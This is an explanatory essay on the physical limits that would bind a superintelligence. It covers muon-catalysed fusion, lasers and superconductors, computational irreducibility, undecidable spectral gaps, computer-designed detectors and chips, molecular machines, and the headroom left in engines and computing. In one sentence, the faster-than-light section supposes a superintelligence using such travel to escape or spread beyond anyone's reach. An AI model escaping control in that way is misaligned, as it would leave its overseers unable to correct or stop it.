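Another candidate is a disagreement over how long neutrons last. Experiments that trap neutrons and count how many remain give an average lifetime of about 878 seconds, but some that count the decays in a beam of neutrons give about 888. The most likely explanation is an error in one of the methods. If the difference is real, about one neutron in a hundred may be decaying into something that the beam experiments don't detect. That would be new physics in an ordinary particle, though it isn't clear how anyone could use it.

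### Machines that leave the everyday-life regime

Carroll's claim covers the conditions people ordinarily meet, but a superintelligence could build machines that create other conditions. Another reader of *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* points out that future everyday life may include devices that connect exotic phenomena to the fields we observe easily. *Physics of Everyday Life* gives satellite navigation as an existing example. Relativity makes clocks on the satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and light travels 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds, so engineers have to correct for an effect that no clock in Einstein's day could have detected.

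The best objection to using Carroll's argument to set limits on a superintelligence is that the argument doesn't cover what would happen in a machine that operated well above 10^11 eV. But a new particle or force would be useful only if a machine could reach the energy at which it appears, it interacted with ordinary matter strongly enough to have an effect, and whatever the machine produced lasted long enough to use.

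Carroll points out that heavy undiscovered particles would usually decay almost at once. The exceptions are particles that some conservation law prevents from decaying, as conservation of electric charge does for the electron.

A magnetic monopole, a particle with only a north or only a south magnetic pole, would be an exception of this kind. Some theories that unify the forces predict monopoles that are stable and can make protons decay without being used up. A supply of them could turn ordinary matter into energy far more completely than fusion does. They would easily satisfy two of the conditions, but each would have a mass of around 10^25 eV, much too heavy for any foreseeable accelerator to make. A superintelligence would have to find some left over from the Big Bang, and searches have shown these must be very rare if they exist at all.

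Neutrinos are hard to use because they interact so weakly with matter. They can pass straight through the Earth, which would make them useful for sending messages to submarines. In 2012 physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, used a neutrino beam to send the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of rock. This took a large accelerator and a detector weighing about 170 tonnes, and the data rate was only about 0.1 bits per second. A superintelligence could probably do much better, but it couldn't make neutrinos interact more strongly.

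The most energetic cosmic rays, at about 10^20 eV, produce collisions in the atmosphere some thirty times as energetic as the Large Hadron Collider's. Such collisions have happened for billions of years without visibly damaging the Earth, so a single one is unlikely to set off a catastrophe. But this doesn't rule out a useful effect that appears only when someone collects the products or arranges many collisions in a particular way.

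### Muon-catalysed fusion as a test

The muon comes closer to meeting the conditions than almost any other exotic particle. Accelerators can make it, it has the same electric charge as the electron, and it lives for 2.2 microseconds, longer than any other unstable particle except the neutron. It can also cause nuclear fusion at room temperature. According to *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026), F. C. Frank proposed the idea in 1947, and Luis Alvarez and colleagues found the effect by chance in 1956.

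Yin, Kou and Chen (2026), in *Muon-Catalyzed Nuclear Fusion*, describe how it works. A muon enters a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and takes the place of an electron. Because it is 207 times as heavy as an electron, it holds the two nuclei about 260 times closer together than they are in an ordinary hydrogen molecule. They fuse in about a trillionth of a second and release 1.76 × 10^7 eV. The muon usually escapes and starts again, but sometimes it sticks to the helium nucleus that the fusion produced. The average number of fusions per muon is

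X = 1/(λ_μ/λ_c + ω)

where λ_μ is the rate at which muons decay, λ_c is the rate at which a muon completes cycles, and ω is the chance that it sticks each time. With a decay rate of 4.55 × 10^5 per second, 2 × 10^8 cycles per second and a sticking chance of 0.45 per cent, X is about 148.

Making a muon takes about 5 × 10^9 eV, and 150 fusions return only 53 per cent of that energy. Breaking even takes about 284 fusions. A longer life wouldn't be enough by itself, because even a muon that never decayed would stick after an average of 222 fusions, too few to break even. Yin and colleagues project much higher yields from techniques such as lining up the spins of the nuclei and muons, but nobody has yet demonstrated those yields.

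A power station would also have to turn the heat into electricity to make more muons. *A Lawson-inspired Cycle-Closure Criterion for Deuterium--Tritium Muon-Catalyzed Fusion* (2026) accounts for the energy lost in this conversion by dividing the energy needed to make a muon by the useful energy from each fusion. If all the energy needed to make the muon were supplied as electricity and the station converted 40 per cent of the fusion energy into electricity, it would need about 710 fusions per muon just to keep itself running.

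People who expect a superintelligence to do better can find some encouragement in the history of muon-catalyzed fusion. J. D. Jackson calculated that a muon could never cause more than 85 fusions, but in the early 1980s Steven Jones and colleagues at Los Alamos measured more than 150. Jackson's calculation had left out that a muon stuck to a fast-moving helium nucleus can be knocked off in later collisions. His mistake was about what followed from the known laws, and finding it required no new physics.

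*Science of Nuclear Fusion* also says that American funding dried up around 1990, partly because people confused the research with the discredited cold fusion claims of 1989. One of its authors, who reviewed the field as early as 1979, thinks the true maximum may be above 500 fusions per muon. That would pass the simple break-even point but still fall short of 710. A superintelligence might reach 710 by making muons with less energy or by reducing sticking. An undiscovered particle would be more promising only if it improved on the muon in the energy needed to make it, its lifetime or its strength of interaction.

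### Faster-than-light travel and the absence of visitors

Faster-than-light travel is probably the most dramatic advantage new physics could offer, and it would let a superintelligence escape or spread beyond anyone's reach. Relativity gives a strong reason to doubt that it is possible, because a ship that could outrun light in any direction could also be used to send messages into the past. Another reason for doubt is that no aliens seem to have visited us, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

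The absence of alien visitors is somewhat surprising even if ships are slow. At one per cent of the speed of light, a civilisation could cross our galaxy in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If faster-than-light travel were possible, their absence would be more surprising, because visitors could also come from hundreds of billions of other galaxies.

How strongly the absence of visitors counts against faster-than-light travel depends on how common civilisations that travel are. Let n be the number we would expect to have reached us by now if faster-than-light travel were possible. If they arise independently, the chance that none has come is e^-n. Suppose someone initially gives faster-than-light travel an even chance, and thinks visitors are very unlikely without it. The absence of visitors should lower her estimate to under one per cent if n is 5, but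 hardly change it if n is 0.01. Nobody knows how often life begins or how often it produces a civilisation that travels, so n could be either of these numbers or far outside that range.

There are other reasons to treat the argument as weak evidence. Visitors might come and stay hidden, or might not want to come. If they usually took over the planets they reached, people could only find themselves on a planet that nobody had reached, whatever the laws of physics allowed. The absence of visitors is also much weaker evidence against some imaginable kinds of faster-than-light travel, which would only work between places that someone had already reached more slowly, for example by carrying one end of a gateway there.

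The argument also applies only to discoveries whose effects would reach us across space. It counts against faster-than-light travel, and against an energy source so powerful that its users would rebuild whole galaxies, since astronomers could see the results. It isn't evidence against a new force that made a better computer or weapon possible, because a civilisation in another galaxy could use either for a million years without our noticing.

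## The case that known laws leave many unforeseen designs

A superintelligence could also surprise people without discovering new physics. People have built only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, and some untried arrangements of matter might do things nobody expects.

Proteins show how large the number of possible designs can be. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and living things make nearly all of their proteins from the same 20 kinds. A chain of 100, which is short for a protein, has 20 possibilities at each place, so there are 20^100 different chains, or about 10^130. Each would weigh about 2 × 10^-20 grams. If someone turned the entire mass of the Earth into such chains, no two alike, and replaced them all with untried ones every second for the age of the universe, they would have tried about 10^65 chains, or about one in every 10^65 possible chains.

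But perhaps none of the untried chains are remarkable. In 2001 the biochemists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about 6 × 10^12 proteins, each with 80 amino acids in random order, and looked for any that could bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells. They estimated that about one in 10^11 could. So a blind search can find a simple function quite quickly, and the rest of the space might contain little except more ways of doing the same things. Better evidence is how often people who knew the laws have been surprised by what the laws permit.

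In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) suspects that many economists are unmoved by warnings about catastrophic technology because their training gives them much less feeling than physicists or chemists have for how much potential lies hidden in the physical world. One of his examples is the atomic bomb, in which two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, can destroy a city when they come together in the right way. But the bomb also depended on new physics, since physicists had to discover the neutron and nuclear fission before anyone could design one, so the laser is a better example of an unforeseen design that known laws allowed.

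### Discoveries that came decades after the laws

In 1917 Albert Einstein worked out that light can make an atom give out more light. If an atom is holding extra energy, and a photon (a particle of light) with exactly that energy passes by, the atom may release its energy as a second photon identical to the first. A laser builds up its beam through this process, called stimulated emission, as two photons become four and four become eight. But nobody made a laser until 1960, when Theodore Maiman used a ruby rod and a flash lamp made for photography.

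The difficulty is that an atom without the extra energy absorbs the photon instead, and in ordinary matter almost all the atoms are in that state. At temperature T, the ratio of atoms with the extra energy E to atoms without it is

e^(-E/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For the red light of Maiman's laser, the ratio at room temperature is about 10^-30. Heating the ruby raises the ratio but can never bring it up to one, so no amount of heat makes a laser. Someone had to think of another way to get most of the atoms into the high-energy state, and of putting mirrors at the ends so that the light would pass through them again and again.

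In 1954 Charles Townes and his students built the maser, which does with microwaves what a laser does with light. Townes later recalled that Niels Bohr and John von Neumann had both told him it couldn't produce such a pure frequency. Von Neumann knew all the laws he needed but had missed one step of reasoning, and about fifteen minutes later he came back and said Townes was right.

Nobody could have found high-temperature superconductors by thinking for fifteen minutes. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM found the first one while testing a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. It began to lose its electrical resistance at about 35 degrees above absolute zero, while the previous record, set in 1973, was 23 degrees. Early the next year, other researchers found a related ceramic that worked at 93 degrees. Bernd Matthias, who had discovered hundreds of superconductors,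 is credited with rules of thumb that advised people to avoid oxides, magnetic materials and insulators, but the new superconductors came from a family of magnetic, insulating oxides. French chemists had made a very similar ceramic and published its recipe in 1985, but they hadn't cooled it far enough to notice that it was a superconductor.

A physicist who saw that recipe in 1985, with a note claiming it would break the record, would have had good reasons to doubt the claim and no way to calculate whether it was true. By the definition in the first section, the recipe would have been an unrecognisable strategy, even though she knew all the laws that governed it. But she could have baked a sample and tested it within days.

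In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson explained why such things happen. He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that anyone could start from them and reconstruct the world. One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that turns itself inside out about thirty billion times a second and so spends equal time in each form. The underlying equations treat left and right alike, and ammonia's behaviour reflects this. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, could in principle flip between its left- and right-handed forms too, but in practice it never does. Someone who had studied only small molecules would have little reason to expect large ones to come in permanent left- and right-handed versions. Anderson also pointed out that physicists took about thirty years to explain ordinary superconductivity after they had all the laws they needed.

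Laughlin and Pines also point out that some properties of large collections of particles are exact. For example, the magnetic field through a superconducting ring comes in fixed units, which are the same however impure the metal is. But physicists can solve the equations accurately for only about ten particles, as described in the first section. For larger collections they have to approximate, and an approximate calculation can't show that a result is exact. Laughlin and Pines think people discover such behaviour by experiment and then look for the principle behind it.

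This argument also applies to a superintelligence, since it would have the same equations and would have to approximate too. But it might approximate much better or test ceramics much faster, so it could find the next such material before humans did, and knowing the laws would not have let humans foresee it.

### Wolfram on what a final theory would leave unknown

Stephen Wolfram, who created the mathematical software Mathematica, argues in *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?* (2009) that these surprises won't stop once physicists have a complete theory and fast enough computers. He thinks that even someone who had the final theory of physics often couldn't tell which devices were possible.

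His reason is computational irreducibility. An astronomer can put a date into a formula to find where a planet will be in a thousand years, without following it day by day. A computationally irreducible process has no such shortcut.

Wolfram's best-known example, from his earlier work, is a pattern called Rule 30. It starts with a row of white cells with a single black one in the middle. In each new row, a cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if the left-hand cell of those three is black and the other two are white, or if the left-hand cell is white and at least one of the others is black. The rule is simple, but the middle column of cells looks random. Nobody has found a way to tell the colour of that column's billionth cell without in effect working through the rows, though nobody has proved that it's impossible.

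Wolfram thinks that irreducible processes are common. To predict a system faster than it runs, he says, the predictor has to be capable of more sophisticated computation than the system. He has found that even systems with very simple rules can often carry out any computation that a computer can. His Principle of Computational Equivalence says that this is the usual case, and he supports it with many examples but no general proof. If he is right, neither humans nor their successors can predict most of nature faster than it runs.

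Finding out what is possible is harder than predicting what one machine will do. A finite computation can in principle determine whether a particular design will run for ten years, although it might be far too long to carry out. But suppose an engineer asks whether any arrangement of matter would produce a wormhole, a tunnel between distant parts of space. A simple law might settle the question, as conservation of energy does for perpetual motion machines. If none does, she may have to check the arrangements one at a time. In an infinite universe there are infinitely many, and Wolfram says there might be no method for answering the question.

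The infinite case hardly matters for machines that people might face, because a device of limited size has a finite number of possible designs. That number can still be as large as 10^130.

Wolfram also expects more and more technology to be found by searching rather than designed piece by piece. Engineers normally keep each step simple enough to foresee the result. They could instead choose a goal and search through huge numbers of simple programs for one that achieves it, as Wolfram's own company has done for tasks such as computing mathematical functions and recognising types of phrase. He says that the programs found this way are often surprisingly short, but that people can't readily understand how they work. He expects such technology to resemble a natural system more than a clock.

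Irreducibility limits a superintelligence too, and Wolfram says that no growth in intelligence will let our successors predict everything. But he also says there will always be more "pockets of reducibility", places where a shortcut exists. A superintelligence could find some that humans had missed, and it could run more searches. Wolfram also points out that anything that reliably serves a purpose must be predictable to that extent, so people may be able to say what a machine does without understanding how it works inside.

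### A physical question that no algorithm can always answer

Wolfram suspected that ordinary physics contains questions that no general method can solve. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved this for a question physicists care about, which is whether a material has a spectral gap. The gap is the difference in energy between the material's lowest-energy state and the next one up. A disturbance with less energy than the gap can't excite the material, so if there is no gap, even the slightest disturbance can. Materials often change from one kind of behaviour to another when the gap closes.

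Cubitt and his colleagues studied a material made of a square grid of particles, each of which interacts only with its nearest neighbours, in the same way everywhere. A few small tables of numbers describe it completely. They proved that no algorithm can always work out from those tables whether there is a gap when the grid grows without limit, even if the gap is guaranteed to be either large or absent.

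The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Cubitt and colleagues choose the interactions so that the grid's lowest-energy state contains a complete record of a computer running a given program, with a small energy penalty if the program stops. With a single computer, this penalty would shrink towards zero as the grid grew. So they add a pattern of tiles that never repeats and that contains squares of larger and larger sizes, and run a copy of the program along the edge of each square. If the program stops, every large enough square adds a penalty, and the total keeps growing with the grid. They then couple the grid to a second system so that there is a gap exactly when the program stops. Anyone who could always tell whether there is a gap could therefore solve the halting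 problem, which is impossible.

The theorem doesn't apply to any finite device. If the grid has a fixed size, the gap is the difference between two numbers that a computer can calculate as precisely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. But the theorem still gives engineers a reason to be cautious about small samples of real materials. Some of these grids appear to have no gap at every size up to a certain point, and then suddenly have a large one. No algorithm can find that point in every case, so an engineer who tests larger and larger samples can never be sure that the trend will continue.

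Even this warning may matter little in practice. Cubitt and his colleagues describe their materials as highly artificial, and each particle needs an enormous number of possible states. In 2020 Cubitt and three other physicists extended the result to a single line of particles. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows how fragile that version is. The line divides into segments, and each segment lowers the energy by an amount that shrinks extremely fast as the segment gets longer. If someone adds a fixed energy penalty at each boundary between segments, however tiny, it outweighs this reduction for all segments beyond a certain length. A computer can then answer the question by checking only lines up to that length. Any real material has small errors of this kind. It is unclear whether the two-dimensional grid is equally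 fragile.

The undecidability persists even in infinite materials with no edges. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) give a method for calculating upper bounds that converge on the true gap in such materials, but they prove that no general method can do the same with lower bounds. So a computer can eventually rule out any gap that is too large, but no algorithm can confirm a gap in every material that has one.

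These theorems rule out a universal method for deriving a material's properties from its interactions, even for a superintelligence. But engineers only need answers about particular materials, and they often get them. So undecidability is a much weaker reason to expect surprising machines than the history of lasers and superconductors.

### Designs that computers have found

Computers have now searched parts of the design space for real hardware, so Wolfram's prediction can be compared with what they found. The LIGO observatories in the United States detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, by sending laser light down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave stretches one arm and squeezes the other by much less than the width of an atomic nucleus. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) looked for better layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational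 Wave Detectors*, a preprint published in *Physical Review X* in 2025. They calculate that only ten mirrors and beamsplitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) can be arranged in more than 100 million ways.

The researchers simulated a grid of beamsplitters surrounded by mirrors, which let them turn one layout into another by changing the settings instead of trying each layout separately. Making a mirror perfectly transparent, for example, is the same as removing it. A grid of three cells by three has up to 187 settings. Their program began with thousands of grids, many with random settings, improved them in small steps, kept the best, and removed parts that made no difference. This took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on one processor.

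The researchers compared the new designs with Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each type of signal, so that a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. More than 50 designs did so in simulation. For signals from just after two neutron stars merge, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. It could detect these events 4.1 times as far away, which covers 4.1^3, or about 69, times as much space, so it should detect about 69 times as many of them.

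Krenn and colleagues then simplified three of the designs by hand and worked out what each part did. Most of the designs they examined feed laser light in from the sides of the arms instead of splitting one beam at the corner. In a design for detecting supernovae, the light pushes on mirrors weighing only ten grams, and their movement makes the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding little noise. Physicists already knew that light could act like a spring in this way, but nobody had used the effect in such an arrangement. The researchers found the neutron-star design the least intuitive of the three, and their simplified version of it was only half as sensitive as the original.

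So experts could follow at least some of these designs once they had them, which makes those designs unanticipated strategies rather than unrecognisable ones. The designs have so far only been simulated. The simplified designs had far too much noise from heat, so the researchers had to lengthen some of the shortest light paths from ten centimetres to five metres. One design also needs better mirror coatings to deliver its full benefit. When the program checked sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, it found useless designs that worked well only at those exact frequencies. The researchers say their approach needs a reliable, fairly fast simulator and a clear measure of success, and many fields have no such simulator.

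Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, designed the metal structures that guide, filter and combine signals on a radio chip. Even a small grid of 20 by 20 squares, each either metal or empty, has about 10^120 possible patterns. The team trained a neural network to predict how any pattern would affect a signal, which is much quicker than a full simulation. A second program then varied the patterns and kept those that came closest to what the engineers wanted, producing designs in minutes. The team manufactured a few of these designs, and they worked.

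The layouts look nothing like a human engineer's. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the Princeton group, compares one amplifier to a QR code in an article reported by Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. He says the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Princeton University (2025) also describes the layouts as defying intuition while outperforming traditional chips. These assessments come from the designers and their university. A group at the University of Southern California has a similar method, according to its engineering school's announcement, *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026).

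Sengupta told The Engineer that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". This is close to what Wolfram predicted, though radio engineers still know the laws of electromagnetism and can simulate one of these patterns or measure the finished chip. They can't look at the pattern and explain why one square is metal and the next is empty. They don't need that explanation to check that the chip works, though checking may be harder for other kinds of machine.

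An experiment from the 1990s fits Wolfram's prediction better, because the search took place in a physical chip rather than a simulation. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He used a chip whose connections a computer could rewire, and gave the circuit a hundred cells and no clock to keep time. A program tried random wirings, kept the best, mixed and altered them, and tried again. After a few thousand rounds, it had a circuit that worked almost perfectly. Some of the cells had no wired connection to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. He and his colleagues traced much of what the circuit did, but couldn't identify the physical effect it used to measure time.

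The circuit performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip, because it relied on accidental details of the cells where it had evolved. That is a serious drawback for mass-produced devices. Still, a simple program had used an effect that the commercial chip's designers never intended anyone to use, and this required no new laws of physics.

### Exploratory engineering and the dispute over molecular machines

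A search shows what it happened to find, not what a much better search would find. The engineer Eric Drexler developed a way to say something about future machines without finding or building them, which he calls exploratory engineering. The idea is to design something that nobody can make yet, using only laws that scientists already trust, and to calculate what it would do. If the calculation is right, then the best possible machine is at least as good as this one. In the notation of the first section, where L is the physical limit, a design that achieves D shows that

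D ≤ L

so it puts a floor under what is possible, in the way that a law such as Carnot's puts a ceiling over it.

Spaceflight is a successful example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for a rocket's change in speed:

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen with oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky proposed, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4. The rocket must therefore start out about 8.5 times as heavy as it finishes, which is difficult but not impossible. No one could build such a rocket in 1903, and the first satellite didn't reach orbit until 1957, but the equation already showed that orbit was within reach of chemical fuel.

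Exploratory engineering works only if the designer chooses machines that are easy to analyse and leaves wide margins for error. She doesn't look for the best design, or for one that would be easy to make. So the method finds machines in Wolfram's pockets of reducibility and misses everything else. It also gives some support to the view that a superintelligence would hold few surprises, because it shows that humans can sometimes foresee a technology half a century ahead.

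Drexler's own subject is machines that build things by moving molecules into place. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he describes tiny, stiff arms, made of something like diamond and working in a vacuum, that press reactive molecules against a surface so that they bond exactly where the designer wants. One obvious worry is that heat makes everything shake. For an arm of stiffness s, the typical error in position is

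√(kT/s)

At room temperature, thermal vibration would typically displace the tip of an arm with a stiffness of ten newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm would nearly always hit the right spot. Drexler calculated that a system of such arms could make a one-kilogram object in less than three hours. If each arm places a million atoms a second, that would take about 5 × 10^15 arms.

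Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could never work. He said that a chemical reaction involves many atoms around the place where the bond forms, and that controlling them all would take many "fingers". Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, they wouldn't fit, and they would stick to whatever they were holding. Drexler replied that his design has no such fingers. It holds whole molecules, which then react through ordinary chemistry, and he pointed to the ribosome, the machine in every living cell that joins amino acids into proteins. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water, where nobody could make silicon crystals or steel, and that outside water Drexler had no chemistry to rely on.

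They disagreed about chemistry, not about the laws of physics. The calculation of the arm's shaking is sound, but it doesn't show that any set of reactions could build a useful object, or the arm itself, without forming unwanted bonds. In 2003 physicists in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put it back by mechanical force alone, so at least one such reaction works. In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published calculations for nine molecular tools that they said could build diamond and copies of themselves. The calculations took about 100,000 processor-hours and showed many possible side reactions that a builder would have to avoid. Nobody has built a machine like Drexler's.

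A 2006 report by the US National Research Council took a middle position, concluding that people could calculate how well such systems might perform in theory but couldn't yet predict with confidence the speed, error rate or efficiency they would reach. It recommended experiments. That leaves Drexler's floor uncertain for machines made of diamond. It is much more certain for machines that work in water, because cells are full of them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists artificial ribosomes among the technologies in the book's ending, and notes that researchers are already trying to make them. Smalley's objection doesn't apply to those. If he was right, a superintelligence would be limited to much the same materials as living things use, but it would still have 10^130 short proteins to choose from.

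## How far today's technology is from the physical limits

Headroom, the ratio between a physical limit and today's best, differs enormously from one technology to another.

| Quantity | Formula | Limit | Today's best | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a signal | c | 3.0 × 10^8 m/s | 3.0 × 10^8 m/s (radio) | 1 |
| Exhaust speed of a hydrogen-oxygen rocket | √(2q) | 5.2 km/s | 4.5 km/s | 1.2 |
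| Efficiency of a solar cell with one absorbing layer | highest electrical power ÷ sunlight | 33.7% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| The same, with two layers | as above | 43% | 35.5% | 1.2 |
| Efficiency of a gas power plant | 1 − T_c/T_h | 82% | 64% | 1.3 |
| 4-bit operations per joule, conventional silicon | 1/(switching + wiring energy) | about 5 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^13 | about 340 |
| Energy from a kilogram of fuel | mc^2 | 9 × 10^16 J | 4 × 10^12 J (reactor fuel) | about 20,000 |
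| 8-bit operations per joule, if each erases ten bits | 1/(10 kT ln 2) | 3.5 × 10^19 | 7 × 10^12 | about 5 million |
| Logical operations per second in one kilogram | 2mc^2/πħ | 5.4 × 10^50 | about 10^17 | over 10^33 |
| Time for a machine to copy itself | none known | 20 minutes or less | no factory does it | unknown |

### Engines, solar cells and rockets

The limit on heat engines comes from entropy, a measure of disorder that never decreases overall. An engine that takes in 100 joules of heat at temperature T_h also takes in 100/T_h of entropy, and it must get rid of at least that much by releasing heat at a lower temperature T_c, where each joule carries more entropy. So it must release at least 100 × T_c/T_h joules, and the largest share it can turn into work is the Carnot efficiency, 1 − T_c/T_h, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine working between 1,700 and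 300 degrees on that scale can turn at most about 82% of the heat into work.

The best gas plants burn gas in one turbine and use its waste heat to make steam for another. *GE Turbine Powers French Plant That Guinness Calls 'World's Most Efficient'* describes one that runs close to the melting point of steel, roughly 1,700 degrees above absolute zero. The record efficiency, according to Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*, is 64.18 per cent, set at Keadby in England in 2024. These plants fall short of 82 per cent partly because the hot gas cools as it gives up its heat, so most of the heat enters the steam at well below the peak temperature.

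Engineers have been closing this gap slowly. *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011) reports that a German plant reached 60.75 per cent in 2011, and Power Magazine's *GE HA Turbine Snags Another World Record for CCGT Efficiency* gives 62.22 per cent for 2016 and 63.08 per cent for a later plant in Japan. The turbine maker GE says that raising efficiency by one per cent normally takes ten years. The records have risen faster, by about 3.4 percentage points in 13 years, though the test methods weren't identical. At that pace, they would reach 82 per cent in another 70 years.

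A superintelligence could raise the Carnot limit by inventing materials that survive more heat. At 2,500 degrees the limit is 88 per cent. It could also use a fuel cell, which makes electricity without a heat engine, so the Carnot limit doesn't apply. But even a perfect fuel cell would get only about 1.6 times as much electricity from the gas as Keadby does, because the gas contains no more energy than that.

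Solar cells show how a new design can get past an old limit. In a cell with one absorbing layer, a photon frees an electron only if its energy exceeds a threshold called the band gap. Photons with less energy pass through, and any energy above the gap is lost as heat. A material with a smaller gap absorbs more photons but gets less energy from each. Even with the best compromise, and allowing for the light it must give off, such a cell can convert at most 33.7 per cent of the energy in sunlight into electricity.

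The best cell of this kind on the record chart kept by NLR, the American energy laboratory formerly called NREL, uses gallium arsenide and reaches 29.1 per cent. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) reports 28.1 per cent for a silicon cell and 28.0 per cent for a tiny cell made of perovskite, a much newer material.

Stacking a perovskite layer on silicon lets the top layer use the energetic photons and the bottom layer use the rest. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) reports that a stacked cell reached 35.5 per cent in July 2026, which is above the 33.7 per cent limit for a single layer. The limit for two layers is about 43 per cent, and an unlimited number of layers could reach about 68 per cent in ordinary sunlight. Taking 33.7 per cent as the limit for all solar cells would therefore have been a mistake,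 but not a large one, since no panel can produce more energy than the sunlight that falls on it, and that is less than three times what the best cell already delivers.

For rockets, switching to a different design can gain more than perfecting the current one. Burning hydrogen with oxygen releases about 13 million joules per kilogram of the mixture. If all of that energy, q, went into the motion of the exhaust, the exhaust speed would be √(2q), or 5.2 kilometres a second. The best engines reach about 4.5. By the rocket equation in the previous section, a perfect hydrogen-oxygen engine would reduce the ratio of starting mass to final mass needed to reach orbit only from about 8 to about 6.

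A nuclear rocket heats its hydrogen by passing it through a hot reactor instead of burning it. American engineers who tested such engines on the ground in the 1960s got exhaust speeds of about 8 kilometres a second. That speed would reduce the ratio to about 3.2, although no rocket has ever flown with a nuclear engine of this kind. The limit of 5.2 kilometres a second applies to one chemical reaction, so we can infer little from it about what a superintelligence could launch by other means.

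### What computers could gain

Computing has a limit of a different kind, on the energy it takes to forget something. Suppose a computer resets a bit to 0 without keeping any record of whether it was 0 or 1. Two possible starting states have become one. The laws of physics don't let information vanish like this, so the difference has to end up in the surroundings, as heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the heat must be at least

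kT ln 2

for each erased bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its latest-generation Rubin chips can do 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second on 4-bit numbers. That is 7 × 10^-14 joules per operation, enough to erase about 25 million bits at Landauer's limit. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers should require erasing only a few bits.

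Much of that gap is out of reach for CMOS chips, the standard kind today. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how far these chips could improve. They started with the energy needed to switch one transistor. Heat would keep flipping a bit held in place by an energy barrier of only kT ln 2, so they allowed ten to a few hundred times as much. They then estimated that each operation switches 30 to 3,000 transistors, and added the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They found that the current leaking through idle transistors was negligible.

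The central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022. Compared with Nvidia's figures for the Rubin data centre, the limit is about 340 times higher for 4-bit numbers and 180 times higher for 16-bit ones. The estimate could be off by a factor of about five in either direction, so the possible improvement could be less than a hundredfold or more than a thousandfold.

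In a self-described rough note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also consider computers built in other ways. They suppose that an operation on 8-bit numbers has to erase about ten bits, since two numbers go in and only one comes out. At Landauer's limit, that allows about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, millions of times more than today's chips can do. This leaves out the extra energy needed for reliability. If reliable erasure takes 50 times the minimum energy, the possible improvement falls to a factor of about 100,000, which is still far more than power plants have left.

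Even Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run in reversible steps, each of which keeps enough information to undo it. In principle, a computer that worked this way could recover almost all the energy it used. Engineers have built small reversible circuits that waste less energy, but Ho and his colleagues leave these out of their analysis because using them would require a substantial redesign of the chip. Nobody knows whether large reversible circuits would be practical.

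### Whether the brain is close to a limit

Yudkowsky and Soares think that human brains are far from the physical limits and that machines could get close to them. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they point out that machines could think much faster than people, go without sleep, copy themselves and exchange experiences. Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows.

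The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase 7 × 10^21 bits a second at body temperature. It has about 10^14 connections between neurons, each passing on perhaps one signal a second, so the energy used per signal could erase tens of millions of bits. If each signal does the equivalent of erasing only ten bits, then by this rough calculation the brain uses millions of times the minimum energy physics requires.

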